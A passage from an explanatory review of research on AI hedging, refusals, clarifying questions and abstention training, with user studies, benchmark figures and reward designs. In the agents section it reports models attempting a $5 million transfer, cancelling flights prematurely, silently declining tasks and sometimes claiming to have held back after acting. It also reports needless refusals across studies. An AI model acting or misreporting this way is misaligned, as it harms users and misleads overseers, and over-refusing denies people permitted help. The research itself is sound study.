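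Players who had encountered false confidence made good choices in 76% of the early rounds and 86% of the later ones. Those who had encountered needless hedging went from 66% to 98%, which matched the group whose Marvin had been reliable all along. Zhou and colleagues dropped the worst-scoring fifth of players to exclude careless ones, so typical scores would be lower. False confidence did more lasting damage to people's judgment than needless hedging did, which is a reason for an assistant to hedge when it is unsure whether to.

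### Percentages, labels and words

People may not treat a percentage differently from "I think", even though it is more precise. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Each person saw one answer, which was right or wrong. Some saw only the answer, while others also saw a label giving "high" or "low" confidence, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, or source icons with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt.

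In a study by Warren and colleagues, people rated answers marked as high confidence 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy and those marked as low confidence 3.62. Perceived accuracy didn't differ reliably whether confidence was expressed as a percentage, a label or a sentence, though labels earned very slightly more trust than percentages. A warning that lowers an accuracy rating by 0.15 points seems unlikely to stop many people from acting on an answer, although the researchers measured only impressions.

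People could also barely tell from the answers themselves which ones were right. Across the three topics, they rated wrong answers 3.63 for accuracy on average and right answers 3.78. One of the wrong answers gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day, when the right dose was 100 mg.

When Warren and colleagues then told people whether the answer was right, the indicators no longer affected trust. In the groups that had seen a confidence level, trust rose by 0.45 points if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong. The timing matters because people in real life often learn that an answer was wrong only after they have used it, if they learn it at all.

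Interviews with eight chatbot users suggest one reason percentages don't help more. Some took "85% confident" to mean the answer had an 85% chance of being right. Others thought 85% of the answer was accurate, or that 85% of it came from the source. One assumed high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so they wouldn't need to. That reading could also explain why the diagram in Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment led people to check less. An assistant that gives a number should at least say what it is a percentage of.

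Most of the eight participants preferred percentages to labels, and in a separate survey of 1,000 chatbot users, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health. But when these users checked answers, searching online was one of the most common methods, and asking the chatbot how confident it was ranked among the least common. That people say they want confidence information is therefore weak evidence that they would use it well.

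### What raters prefer

Many developers train models on the choices of raters, who read two responses and pick the better one. Zhou and colleagues searched four datasets of these choices and found hedges in 5.02% of the rejected responses and 4.47% of the chosen ones. When a hedged response was paired with a plain one, raters picked the hedged one 9% less often. Emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain" were also slightly more common among rejected responses.

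These differences are small, and hedged responses may have been worse in other ways, since nobody held the content constant. The effect was much clearer in a reward model, a program trained on these datasets to score responses as raters would. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions about capital cities, each followed by only the opening of a response, so differences in the answers could not affect the scores. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedges −1.86.

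The datasets and the reward model date from 2023 or earlier, and current ones may differ. But they suggest the hedges that made people more accurate in the medical experiment also made the assistant less appealing, so a developer who trains on what people like will tend to remove them.

### Refusals and named gaps

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, compared reactions to right answers, wrong answers and refusals. Their 599 American participants each read 18 questions on general topics such as health, law and finance, with responses written in advance by GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. One group saw nine right answers and nine wrong ones. The others saw two or four refusals among the 18 responses. Some refusals gave no reason, while others added that the system couldn't find enough relevant information or had found conflicting information.

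People in every group preferred wrong answers to refusals, even though they could partly tell that the wrong answers were less accurate. On a five-point satisfaction scale, wrong answers scored about 0.75 points lower than right ones. Refusals scored about 1.9 points lower than the average for right and wrong answers.

Giving a reason for refusing helped when refusals were rare. When two of the 18 responses were refusals, a reason raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. When four were refusals, satisfaction with them rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be chance. Whether the reason was insufficient or conflicting information made no difference. Two explained refusals lowered average satisfaction across all 18 responses only slightly, from 3.38 to 3.21, so an assistant that seldom refuses and explains why may reduce satisfaction only a little.

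Nahar and colleagues found no sign that people put more faith in an assistant's answers when it sometimes refuses to give one. People rated the answers of a system that sometimes refused as no more accurate than those of a system that never did. They had no reason to rate them higher in this experiment, because refusing didn't make the remaining answers any better, and about half the answers given were wrong in every group. A system that refused only when it would have been wrong might earn a better reputation over time.

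The preference for wrong answers over refusals also depends on people not finding out that the answers are wrong. Nahar and colleagues' participants rated each response without learning whether it was right, and wrong answers had no consequences for them. Warren and colleagues found that people's overall impression of a chatbot fell by 1.85 points on a five-point scale once they learned that its answer was wrong. People harmed by a wrong answer, for example by taking the wrong tablets, would probably have preferred a refusal.

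None of this shows what people do after a refusal. Nahar and colleagues asked whether people intended to use the system in the future, but only as one of 13 items in an overall rating. They didn't let people rephrase the question, search elsewhere or switch to another assistant. Direct evidence on these choices appears scarce, so the worry that users would leave a cautious assistant is plausible but largely untested.

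There is even less evidence on how people respond when an assistant names the missing fact. The closest comparison is an explained refusal, but "I couldn't find sufficient relevant information" leaves out both what the evidence supports and which fact is missing. A reply such as "it's one of two drugs, and the marking on the tablet will show which" offers much more, so people would probably receive it better than the score of 1.91 suggests. Admitting doubt may also send people to look elsewhere. In the 2024 medical experiment, people in the first-person group said they had used their own internet search for 34% of hedged answers, compared with 23% of unhedged ones. Naming the gap is meant to prompt this kind of search, and it also tells people what to search for.

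### Clarifying questions

*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people treat an answer differently when they are asked a question first. The 180 participants each worked through three everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or planning a trip to New York. Half got a recommendation straight away, while the other half first answered two questions about their preferences.

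Each decision had three parts, and each part had a firm requirement and a choice left to the user. For a smart lock, the requirement was installation within a week, and the choice was whether to fit it oneself or pay someone else. Zheng and colleagues assembled the recommendations from paragraphs that language models had written in advance, so they could match the user's stated preferences and still deliberately include a flaw. For example, a user who wanted to fit the lock might be offered a model that was suitable for self-installation but would take two weeks to arrive, too late to meet the requirement.

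Everyone saw one correct recommendation and two that each broke one requirement. The requirements stayed on the screen, so people could find each flaw by comparing the recommendation with them. Zheng and colleagues chose this kind of flaw after a pilot with 21 people, of whom six spotted a broken requirement and only one spotted a factual error that contradicted the sources.

After reading a recommendation, people either accepted it unchanged or marked the parts they wanted changed and wrote a request to the assistant. The last three rows of the table are ratings out of seven.

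| Measure | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Time reading the recommendation | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Time deciding what to change | 81.0 seconds | 60.4 seconds |
| Accepted a correct recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a flawed recommendation unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Described the flaw in a written request | 38% | 30% |
| Felt the assistant understood their needs | 4.9 | 5.4 |
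| Satisfied with the assistant | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Felt a need to double-check | 5.7 | 5.1 |

All of these differences except the one for describing the flaw were statistically significant, though several only narrowly. Ratings of trust didn't differ reliably between the groups, but when Zheng and colleagues asked directly, 81% of the people who had answered questions agreed that doing so made them trust the result more.

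Some of the extra acceptance is harmless because the recommendations fitted people's wishes better, and requests for a change of preference fell from 19% to 11%. But acceptance rose by about as much for flawed recommendations (13 points) as for correct ones (15 points), so the questions didn't make people better at telling them apart.

The location of the flaw made a large difference. The assistant asked about two of the three parts. People accepted 60% of the recommendations with a flaw in a part it had asked about, and 43% of those with a flaw in the remaining part. They described the flaw in 23% of cases in the first group and 37% in the second. People who got no questions accepted 39% of flawed recommendations, which is close to the 43% and suggests that most of the added overreliance was about matters the user had just discussed.

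Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations. Answering a question may make that part of the decision feel settled, or a paragraph that follows the user's wishes may look right. The experiment can't separate them, because the group without questions got recommendations that followed randomly chosen preferences. An assistant that asks questions will usually also follow the user's preferences. The decisions were also imaginary, and people may check more carefully when choosing an apartment they will live in.

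The result weakens the case for getting more evidence first, because the earlier calculations assumed that asking leads to a right answer. If some answers are still flawed, and people accept 52% of the flawed ones after a question instead of 39%, asking reduces the number of flawed answers that people accept only if it makes flawed answers more than a quarter less common (0.39 ÷ 0.52 = 0.75). Asking for the marking on a tablet easily meets this threshold, because it should turn a 50% guess into a near certainty, but asking about a preference unrelated to the likely error does not.

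This is only a rough guide, since Zheng and colleagues tested questions about preferences, not missing facts. But the same thing could happen with the tablets. A user who has just read out the marking may feel the matter is settled and not notice that the assistant has ignored the other medicine they mentioned. The assistant could reduce this risk by saying what it has learned from the user's reply and what it still hasn't checked.

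### An experiment to compare all four responses

These experiments each test one or two kinds of response, on different questions and with different measures. A fair comparison would give everyone the same partial evidence and vary only the response. Suppose people have to identify a drug, a train or a tax form from a document that narrows the answer to two candidates, one of them right 60% of the time. The researchers would assign people at random to six groups:

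- The assistant says that it can't answer.
- It names the likelier candidate and says that it is about 60% sure.
- It names both candidates and says which fact would decide between them.
- It asks for that fact before answering, and some users can find it while others can't.
- It names the likelier candidate without a hedge.
- There is no assistant.

Some of the documents should contain enough evidence for a full answer, to show whether caution in hard cases makes people trust or doubt the assistant in easy ones. A few of the answers the assistant gives after asking a question should contain a mistake, because Zheng and colleagues found people least watchful then.

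Participants would need to have something at stake, so researchers could pay them for right decisions and deduct money for wrong ones, with a small loss in some tasks and a large one in others. Participants should be free to search the web, rephrase the question, consult a second assistant or give up, with each option taking real time. The main measure would be how much they earn per minute, followed by how often they make a wrong decision. The researchers would ask about trust separately, and tell participants the right answers only afterwards. To find out who stops using the assistant, they could invite everyone back a week later and let them choose between it and one that always answers.

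The experiment would need about 170 people in each group, each making ten decisions. That should give it about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 8 percentage points in wrong decisions, if each person's decisions are as similar to one another as Villavicencio and colleagues assumed when planning their experiment. A first-person hedge had an effect of about that size on wrong answers in the medical experiment.

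The four views imply different results. If readers ignore hedges, which is a premise of the case for withholding, the second group will make almost as many costly mistakes as the fifth, and the first group will make fewer. If readers heed hedges, the second group will accept the guess when little is at stake and check it when a lot is. The case for partial answers implies that the third group will search less aimlessly than the first and make fewer mistakes than the second. The case for asking implies that the fourth group will do best whenever its members can find the missing fact, unless they stop checking after they supply it.

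## Which costs more in practice, a wrong answer or a needless refusal

The threshold for answering depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with a needless refusal. Outside a test, comparing them requires finding out how each mistake affects people. Researchers have counted both mistakes in several fields but have measured the resulting harm much less often, and their figures don't show that either mistake is worse in every use.

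### Medicine

Models tend to answer medical questions even when they lack essential facts. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions from a US medical licensing exam and from AMBOSS, a private set of clinical reasoning questions. They presented each question in four versions: as written, with an added option to abstain, with key details removed, and with both changes.

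Adding the option did the most to make the models less sure and more willing to hold back. Removing the details had a smaller effect, although it was the change that should have made them cautious. Larger models, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning made little difference. The option also made models less sure about complete questions, so some of the extra caution was probably needless.

Annotators then checked a sample of the questions with missing details and judged that abstaining was right for 77.6% of them. The model abstained on only 13.2% of the questions where it should have. When it did abstain, the annotators agreed 71.4% of the time, which is less than the 77.6% expected from abstaining at random. Machcha and colleagues nevertheless take the 71.4% to mean that the model rarely abstains unnecessarily. That figure may also be very rough, because the smallest sample that fits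 all three percentages is 49 questions, with only seven abstentions.

These counts don't show which mistake hurts patients more. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) comes closer, because it rates the possible harm of AI recommendations in electronic consultation cases and includes "do nothing" as a comparison. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) summarizes the results for 20 language models and four medical tools that retrieve documents. These systems' recommendations could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors.

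A model that recommends the right drug but leaves out a necessary blood test has made an omission, but it hasn't refused to answer. The 80% figure therefore shows that leaving something out, even in a partial answer, isn't automatically safe, but it doesn't show that refusals do more harm than wrong answers.

*IatroBench* (2026) looks specifically for harm from what models leave out of health advice. All six models scored worse for omissions (averages of 0.79 to 2.28) than for harmful advice (0.61 at most). GPT-5.2 gave very little harmful advice, at 0.09, but scored 1.13 for omissions. Llama 4 Maverick had the worst omission score and nearly the worst score for harmful advice, while Claude Opus did fairly well on both, at 0.79 and 0.16. So a model that leaves out more isn't necessarily safer in what it does recommend. (Opus also graded the responses, which may have helped its own scores.)

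### Law

A refusal does the most harm when the person has no other source of help, and many people with legal problems have no lawyer. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) reports that about three-quarters of the 20 million civil cases filed each year in US state courts involve someone without a lawyer. In New York eviction cases in 2013, 98% of tenants had no lawyer.

People without lawyers are also more exposed to wrong answers. Judges and court clerks report that these litigants' filings often omit important facts or bury them in a long story. Lou and Shin argue that the people most likely to get a wrong answer from a model are the least able to spot it.

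Suppose a tenant asks how long they have to respond to an eviction notice, but doesn't say where they live or when the notice arrived. If the assistant says "30 days" and the deadline is ten days, the tenant may lose their home. If it says only that it can't give legal advice, they may also miss the deadline, but at least they know they still need to find it. Asking for the two missing facts takes a few seconds and is better than either response.

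Lou and Shin also cite a finding that models silently supply assumed values for a user's missing facts 41.1% of the time, but the original research measured how often models correctly guessed what a developer wanted. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) left requirements, such as reminding travelers about visas, out of the instructions developers write for their applications, then checked whether models met them anyway. In 41.1% of cases, models met the unstated requirement at least 98% of the time.

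Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* has better evidence of unstated assumptions. The British fact-checking charity asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and graded the answers to 22 of those questions. Many answers were accurate. But when the rules differed between the four nations of the UK, several chatbots gave the rules for one part as if they applied everywhere, without asking where the user lived or covering the alternatives.

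### News

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly tests leading chatbots on false claims circulating online. Researchers ask about each of ten claims in three ways: neutrally, as if the claim were true, and in a way meant to get around safeguards (Euronews, 2025). They count how often chatbots repeat the claim, debunk it or give no answer.

| Round | Repeated the claim | Gave no answer | Debunked the claim |
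|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

The figures for the two Augusts are from NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), which attributes the rise in false claims to a "structural tradeoff" in which chatbots stopped declining to answer and began repeating what they found online. But debunks also rose, and the "fail rate" in NewsGuard's monthly reports, which combines false claims and non-answers, fell from 49% to 35%.

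Whether the chatbots got better therefore depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. For every 100 prompts, they gave 17 more false answers and 31 fewer non-answers. They got worse overall if a false answer is more than about 1.8 times as bad as no answer, as it probably is for wartime propaganda.

The other rounds fit a simple tradeoff less well. Both mistakes became rarer between June (figures from NewsGuard, 2025) and July. NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) suggests that July had fewer breaking stories to generate new falsehoods. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) points out that chatbots also gained web access between the two Augusts. Bad search results could therefore explain part of the rise.

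Chatbots differed widely in how often they repeated false claims, even when none declined to answer. According to The Decoder, Claude repeated them 10% of the time in August 2025, Gemini about 17% and Perplexity almost half. Perplexity had debunked every claim a year earlier, so its new errors can't have come from refusing less. In January 2026, the overall rate was still more than 28%, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

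For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC had journalists in 18 countries test ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, compared with 3% in an earlier BBC study. Journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers to the main set of questions, most often with sources.

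The BBC's own results, which allow a rough comparison between the two studies, show that both refusals and errors fell. Refusals dropped from 13 to one, and the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37%. Gemini made 12 of the 13 refusals in the first study and none in the second, while the share of its answers with significant accuracy problems fell from 46% to 25%. Better models can apparently reduce both kinds of mistake. A toolkit that the EBU and BBC published with the second study lists refusing legitimate news questions and sounding over-confident as separate faults.

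Answering fewer questions doesn't guarantee better answers either. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a July 2026 test with NewsGuard that used 30 questions based on false stories from Russia, China and Iran. Chatbots debunked about three-quarters of the stories. Google's search engine showed an AI summary for all but three questions, and most of the summaries debunked the story. Microsoft's Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the questions, and most of its summaries didn't debunk the story.

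### Agents

When an assistant acts for someone, its mistake may be impossible to undo. Suppose a user asks it to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one. If it cancels first and then finds that the next flight is full, the user has no flight.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. Each pair has one task the agent can do as asked and a second version in which the researchers changed one detail so that the agent should refuse or ask a question. A model gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so a model that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

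| Model | Right when it should act | Right when it should hold back | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of all 17 | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.7 are tied for first place, but they make different mistakes. If half of all requests called for holding back, Opus would be the better choice if a wrong action were at least slightly worse than a needless refusal. If only one request in 20 did, a wrong action would have to be about 20 times as bad for Opus to be the better choice. These estimates count every failure in the first column as a needless refusal and every failure in the second as a wrong action, which is only roughly true. A mistaken calendar entry may be less than 20 times as bad as a needless refusal, but a mistaken transfer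 of a large sum is surely worse than that.

An agent should need more confidence to delete a file than to write a report, but Liu and colleagues found no reliable evidence that models behave this way. Models correctly held back in 58.5% of the tasks that would change something and 61.8% of those that asked only for information. Three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account didn't hold enough money.

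Agents can reduce the risk by taking the harmless steps first, such as checking for a free seat before cancelling a flight. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the user's rebooking instructions contradicted each other. But checking alone isn't enough. When the problem appeared only during the task, 74% of the failures came after a tool's output had shown it to the model.

In 17.8% of the runs that called for holding back, the agent avoided the harmful action but didn't tell the user it had declined. The user might then think the job was done, which could do as much harm as a mistake. In another 2.6%, the agent took the action and then claimed to have held back. The models all date from mid-2026 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

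### Costs that nobody has counted

None of these researchers followed patients, tenants or news readers to see what happened to them afterwards. A refusal does very little harm if the user finds a better source a minute later, but a lot if they give up. A wrong answer may do no harm if the user checks it. The medical benchmarks rate possible harm, which is more informative than counting errors but doesn't account for what people would actually do.

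Rare, severe harm is especially easy to miss. If one answer in 1,000 did 1,000 times as much harm as a needless refusal, answering would do as much harm on average as needlessly refusing every question. But an audit of 300 answers, about the size of NewsGuard's August 2025 round, would have a 74% chance of containing no such answer.

The choice of questions also limits what an audit can show. NewsGuard selects claims it knows are false, and Google complained to NPR that the questions in their joint test were "rare". The BBC and EBU used real audience questions for their main set but didn't grade refusals, so their refusal rate doesn't distinguish a sensible "we don't know yet" from a needless refusal.

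### Who should set the threshold

Developers set a threshold whether they mean to or not, as the different habits of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.7 show. They have good reasons to set it deliberately, since they can measure how often a model is right at each level of confidence and can fix a mistake for everyone at once. After NPR told Microsoft which questions had gone wrong, Bing stopped showing AI summaries for those questions. But a developer can't know what every answer is for, and may lose customers by setting the threshold high.

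A business that builds the model into its own service knows more about how it will be used. The method Machcha and colleagues used to measure uncertainty requires someone to choose an error rate. They chose 10%, so the model's list of plausible answers should include the right one at least 90% of the time. A hospital could choose 1% instead and accept longer lists, which would more often leave the question open.

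The business should also put its threshold in writing. Yang and colleagues found that a model update was almost twice as likely to cause a large drop in performance on an unstated requirement as on a stated one. Adding many other instructions could undo some of the benefit, because models followed each requirement less reliably as the list grew. A business may set the threshold too high, because customers might sue over a wrong answer, while a needless refusal mostly hurts the customer.

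The argument for letting users decide how much confidence to demand is that they know what they want the answer for and what they will do without it. Some products already give them a little control. DuckDuckGo lets people choose how often its AI summaries appear or turn them off, while Google doesn't let users opt out. But a tenant who doesn't know which facts matter can't easily judge how much confidence to demand, and users shouldn't be able to accept a risk on someone else's behalf.

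It is probably best for developers to set a minimum level of caution where harm could be severe or irreversible, and for businesses to raise it where their use requires. Users could ask for a best guess when a mistake would affect only them. Someone identifying a houseplant could reasonably ask for a guess, but an agent should still confirm the account number before it sends money.

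## Whether training and added checks can produce the behaviour

Developers can train a model to hold back when its evidence falls short, or check its answers before the user sees them. Both approaches have worked in experiments. But a method is of little use if it also blocks many correct answers or works only on the kind of shortfall the researchers had in mind. Most of the training experiments used small models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

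### Training on examples

The simplest method is fine-tuning. Researchers collect questions with documents, write a target response for each question, and train the model to make those responses more likely. The target is the correct answer if the documents support it and "I don't know" if they don't. When Joren and colleagues tried this, their model abstained less, possibly because many of the training examples still paired insufficient documents with an answer.

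Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering*, avoided that problem by pairing each question with three sets of documents: documents that support the answer, the same documents mixed with distracting ones, and the distracting ones alone. They trained Qwen3-8B on 2,147 questions to give the answer for the first two sets and "Insufficient information" for the last. They then compared it with versions trained on only some of this material.

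| Training examples | Right when the documents support an answer | Answered when the support is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 66.1% | 100% |
| Refusals only | 0% | 0% |
| Answers, plus refusals with unrelated documents | 65.6% | 66.6% |
| Answers, plus refusals with closely related documents | 66.1% | 0% |

Training only on questions the evidence can answer fails because it never scores what the model does without support, so a model that guesses does as well as one that abstains. Adding examples of refusals with unrelated documents doesn't help enough, because the model learns to refuse when the text is about something else but still guesses when the text is on topic without containing the answer.

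Li and colleagues estimated that the full method reduced correct answers by only 0.58 percentage points, a difference that could easily be chance. They got similar results with Llama and Mistral models.

But the training carried over badly to evidence that was relevant but insufficient. The model had learned to recognize a failed search, and it still abstained almost every time when a different search program supplied the distracting documents. When the researchers instead left in one supporting document and removed the rest of the chain, it answered 83.1% of the questions. This is like telling the model who directed *Parasite* but not when the director was born.

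*Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA* does train a model on partial evidence. The researchers built a chain of four contexts for each of 2,400 questions: weakly related text, text with a necessary fact missing, text with just enough to answer, and the same text with extra material. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to abstain until the evidence was sufficient and to answer from then on.

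Ordinary fine-tuning would treat the four contexts as separate examples. Evidence Sufficiency Boundary Training also compares neighboring ones. It gives each context a score *s*, which is the log-probability that the model starts to answer minus the log-probability that it abstains. It then adds a penalty of

max(0, *s*₁ + *m*) + max(0, *m* − *s*₂)

where *s*₁ is the score with a fact missing, *s*₂ is the score with just enough evidence, and *m* is a margin. The penalty disappears only if *s*₁ is −*m* or lower and *s*₂ is *m* or higher, so adding the missing fact has to turn a clear refusal into a clear answer.

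The trained model switched at the right point in 80.7% of chains, compared with 78.1% for an existing method that teaches the model a special refusal word. Each figure comes from one training run, so the difference may be due to chance. The existing method was better at answering once the evidence was sufficient (93.0% against 83.3%) and at keeping its answer when extra material arrived (90.4% against 71.9%).

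Both methods had a real cost. On ordinary answerable questions, the model with boundary training abstained 23.4% of the time. Its F1 score, which measures how closely its words match the correct answer, was 0.584, compared with 0.660 for a model trained only on answers. In return, the rate of unsupported answers to unanswerable questions was 9.5% instead of 77.8%. (Those questions were new, but they came from the same three datasets as the training examples.)

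Training on partial evidence seems to teach a model to handle it. The model abstained in 93.4% of the contexts that came before the switching point. Half of these were only weakly related to the question, so even if it abstained on all of those, it must have abstained on at least 86.8% of the partial ones. Li and colleagues' model abstained on about 17% of its partial contexts. The models and the partial contexts differed, but the gap is so large that the training examples probably explain much of it.

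Fine-tuning can also work where no program can look up the correct answer. Yin (2026), in *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists*, told Qwen2.5-14B to act on analyses whose evidence didn't support their conclusions, for instance because an analysis didn't account for people who hadn't responded to a survey. The original model objected in 10 of 40 cases and the fine-tuned model in all 40. Refusals of sound claims fell from 8.9% to 1.1%. When Yin trained the model on scrambled examples, in which the responses no longer matched the claims, it refused 91.1% of sound claims.

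Yin's results are less impressive than a perfect score suggests. Language models rated the responses, the faults were of a few familiar kinds, and only five of the 281 sound claims came from outside the training distribution. The trained model almost never checked a calculation, so it may have learned to recognise bad arguments by their appearance rather than by testing them.

### Rewards for right, wrong and withheld answers

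Reinforcement learning doesn't need a written response for every question. The model attempts each question several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. What the model learns therefore depends on the scores.

Suppose a right answer earns 1, a withheld answer earns *a* and a wrong answer earns *w*. As with the marking schemes described earlier, answering pays when the chance *p* of being right satisfies

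*p* > (*a* − *w*)/(1 − *w*)

The table applies this to the ten questions from the case for withholding, where the model's chance of being right ranges from 0.95 down to 0.2.

| Right | Withheld | Wrong | Answers when *p* is above | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 | 6 |
| 1 | 0 | −3 | 0.75 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The top row shows right-or-wrong grading, which Kalai and colleagues blame for guessing. A model trained with it always guesses. In the bottom row, declining to answer gets the same score as a right answer, so the model always declines.

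Developers commonly train reasoning models on math problems using the scores in the top row. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured the effect on four small models. They took about 40,000 competition problems and had OpenAI's o3-mini make some unanswerable, mostly by deleting a condition or making it vague. Every problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

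One problem originally asked which number had been erased from a list of consecutive whole numbers starting with 1, given the average of the rest. Without the words "starting with 1", the problem has no single solution. Given that version, a model with standard training assumed the list had 18 numbers and confidently answered 37.

After standard training, the models refused almost none of the unanswerable math problems. Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and gave the models 1 point for refusing them. Each cell in the table shows the result after standard training, followed by the result after training on the mixed problems.

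| Model | Refused unanswerable math | Refused unanswerable factual questions | Right on grade-school math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1%, 73% | 1%, 94% | 90%, 88% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 2%, 90% | 9%, 99% | 90%, 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0%, 75% | 1%, 70% | 83%, 79% |
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | 0%, 1% | 16%, 35% | 80%, 80% |

The mixture worked for the three larger models. Across five sets of answerable problems, it lowered accuracy by at most 10 percentage points, and the largest drops were on a set of only 40 problems. Part of the drop in accuracy may come from the training data. Two of the researchers checked a sample of o3-mini's rewritten problems and found that about 13% were faulty. Training would have rewarded the model for refusing any of these that were still solvable.

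Shi and colleagues conclude that the training generalizes from math to factual questions, but all the factual questions were unanswerable ("Where are all aliens located?"), and the answerable test sets contained mostly math. A model that refused every factual question would have scored 100%, so the 99% score could reflect either good judgment or a new habit of refusing.

### Why the same reward can have opposite effects

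Two papers differ on the effect of the scores in the second row of the reward table (1, 0 and −1). *TruthRL* (2025) reports that this three-way reward kept abstention at a useful level, while right-or-wrong rewards quickly drove it to nearly zero. *KARL* (2026) reports that the three-way reward can push a model into an "abstention trap", where it stops answering before it has learned to answer well.

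Both results make sense given how the training algorithm, GRPO, works. For a group of attempts at the same question, GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a group has two attempts, one that is wrong and one that withholds an answer. Right-or-wrong grading gives both 0, so the model learns nothing from comparing them. The three-way reward gives −1 and 0, which become −1 and +1 after this scaling, so the model learns to withhold.

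The same reward can help a strong model but lead a weak one to stop answering. Early in training, a weak model may produce many groups of attempts that contain no right answer, and all of these groups push it to withhold. Once the model withholds on every attempt in a group, the rewards are identical and it stops learning from that question. A model that is sometimes right can recover, because *TruthRL* found that groups with at least one right answer reduced abstention again.

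Dividing by the standard deviation also means the reward table offers less control than it seems to. In a group with one wrong and one withheld attempt, the wrong one gets −1 and the withheld one gets +1, whether the penalty is 1 or 9. The size of the penalty matters only when the group also contains a right answer.

Researchers have tried adjusting the reward a model gets for withholding an answer. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that changing this reward trades accuracy against wrong answers, and that moderate values worked best for larger models. In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) varied the reward according to how consistent the model's own attempts were. Their method kept the original accuracy but beat a fixed three-way reward on only 17 of 31 datasets, which is a weak result for a more complicated method.

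### Rewarding a correct account of what is missing

Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, rewarded a model for refusing and for naming the missing information. On an unanswerable question, saying "I don't know" scored 0.3, and a correct explanation added 0.7. On an answerable question, a right answer scored 1, a wrong one 0, and "I don't know" −1. A small language model judged whether each explanation matched a reference.

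They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 3B on 4,600 worked examples written by DeepSeek-V3. Then they trained it with the rewards on Shi and colleagues' problems, about 30% of which were unanswerable. The table shows the results on their own test, with some variations.

| Version | Right on answerable questions | Needlessly refused | Refused unanswerable questions | Refused and named what was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
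| Original model | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| No unanswerable questions in training | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| No penalty for needless refusals | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |
| Abstain-R1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |
| Original model, five examples in the prompt | 50.4% | 23.2% | 59.2% | 44.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, five examples in the prompt | 70.8% | 15.0% | 66.2% | 60.1% |

The second and third rows show the effects of the two bad rewards. The model trained without unanswerable questions guessed at nearly everything, and the one trained without a penalty for needless refusals refused more than a third of the questions it should have answered.

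Learning to abstain seems to have kept the model's accuracy on answerable questions about 10 points lower than it could have been. Accuracy rose from 48.8% to 57.2%, which Liang and colleagues cite to argue that the training preserved performance on these questions, but a version trained without unanswerable questions reached 67.5%.

The reward for explanations also had less effect than its role in the design suggests. Without it, the model still named the missing information 50.2% of the time. The worked examples mattered far more, since a version without them refused almost as often (65.1%) but named what was missing in only 8.5% of cases. A larger model given five examples in its prompt did better than Abstain-R1 on three of the four measures.

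Liang and colleagues tried the model on two benchmarks that it had not seen in training. On Abstain-QA, refusals of unanswerable questions rose from 30.0% to 40.1%, and needless refusals rose from 15.3% to 16.8%. This is better evidence of generalization than Shi and colleagues' factual questions, because it covers both kinds of refusal. But the 10.1-point gain is much smaller than the 58.7-point gain on Liang and colleagues' own test, which draws on the same kinds of task as the worked examples.

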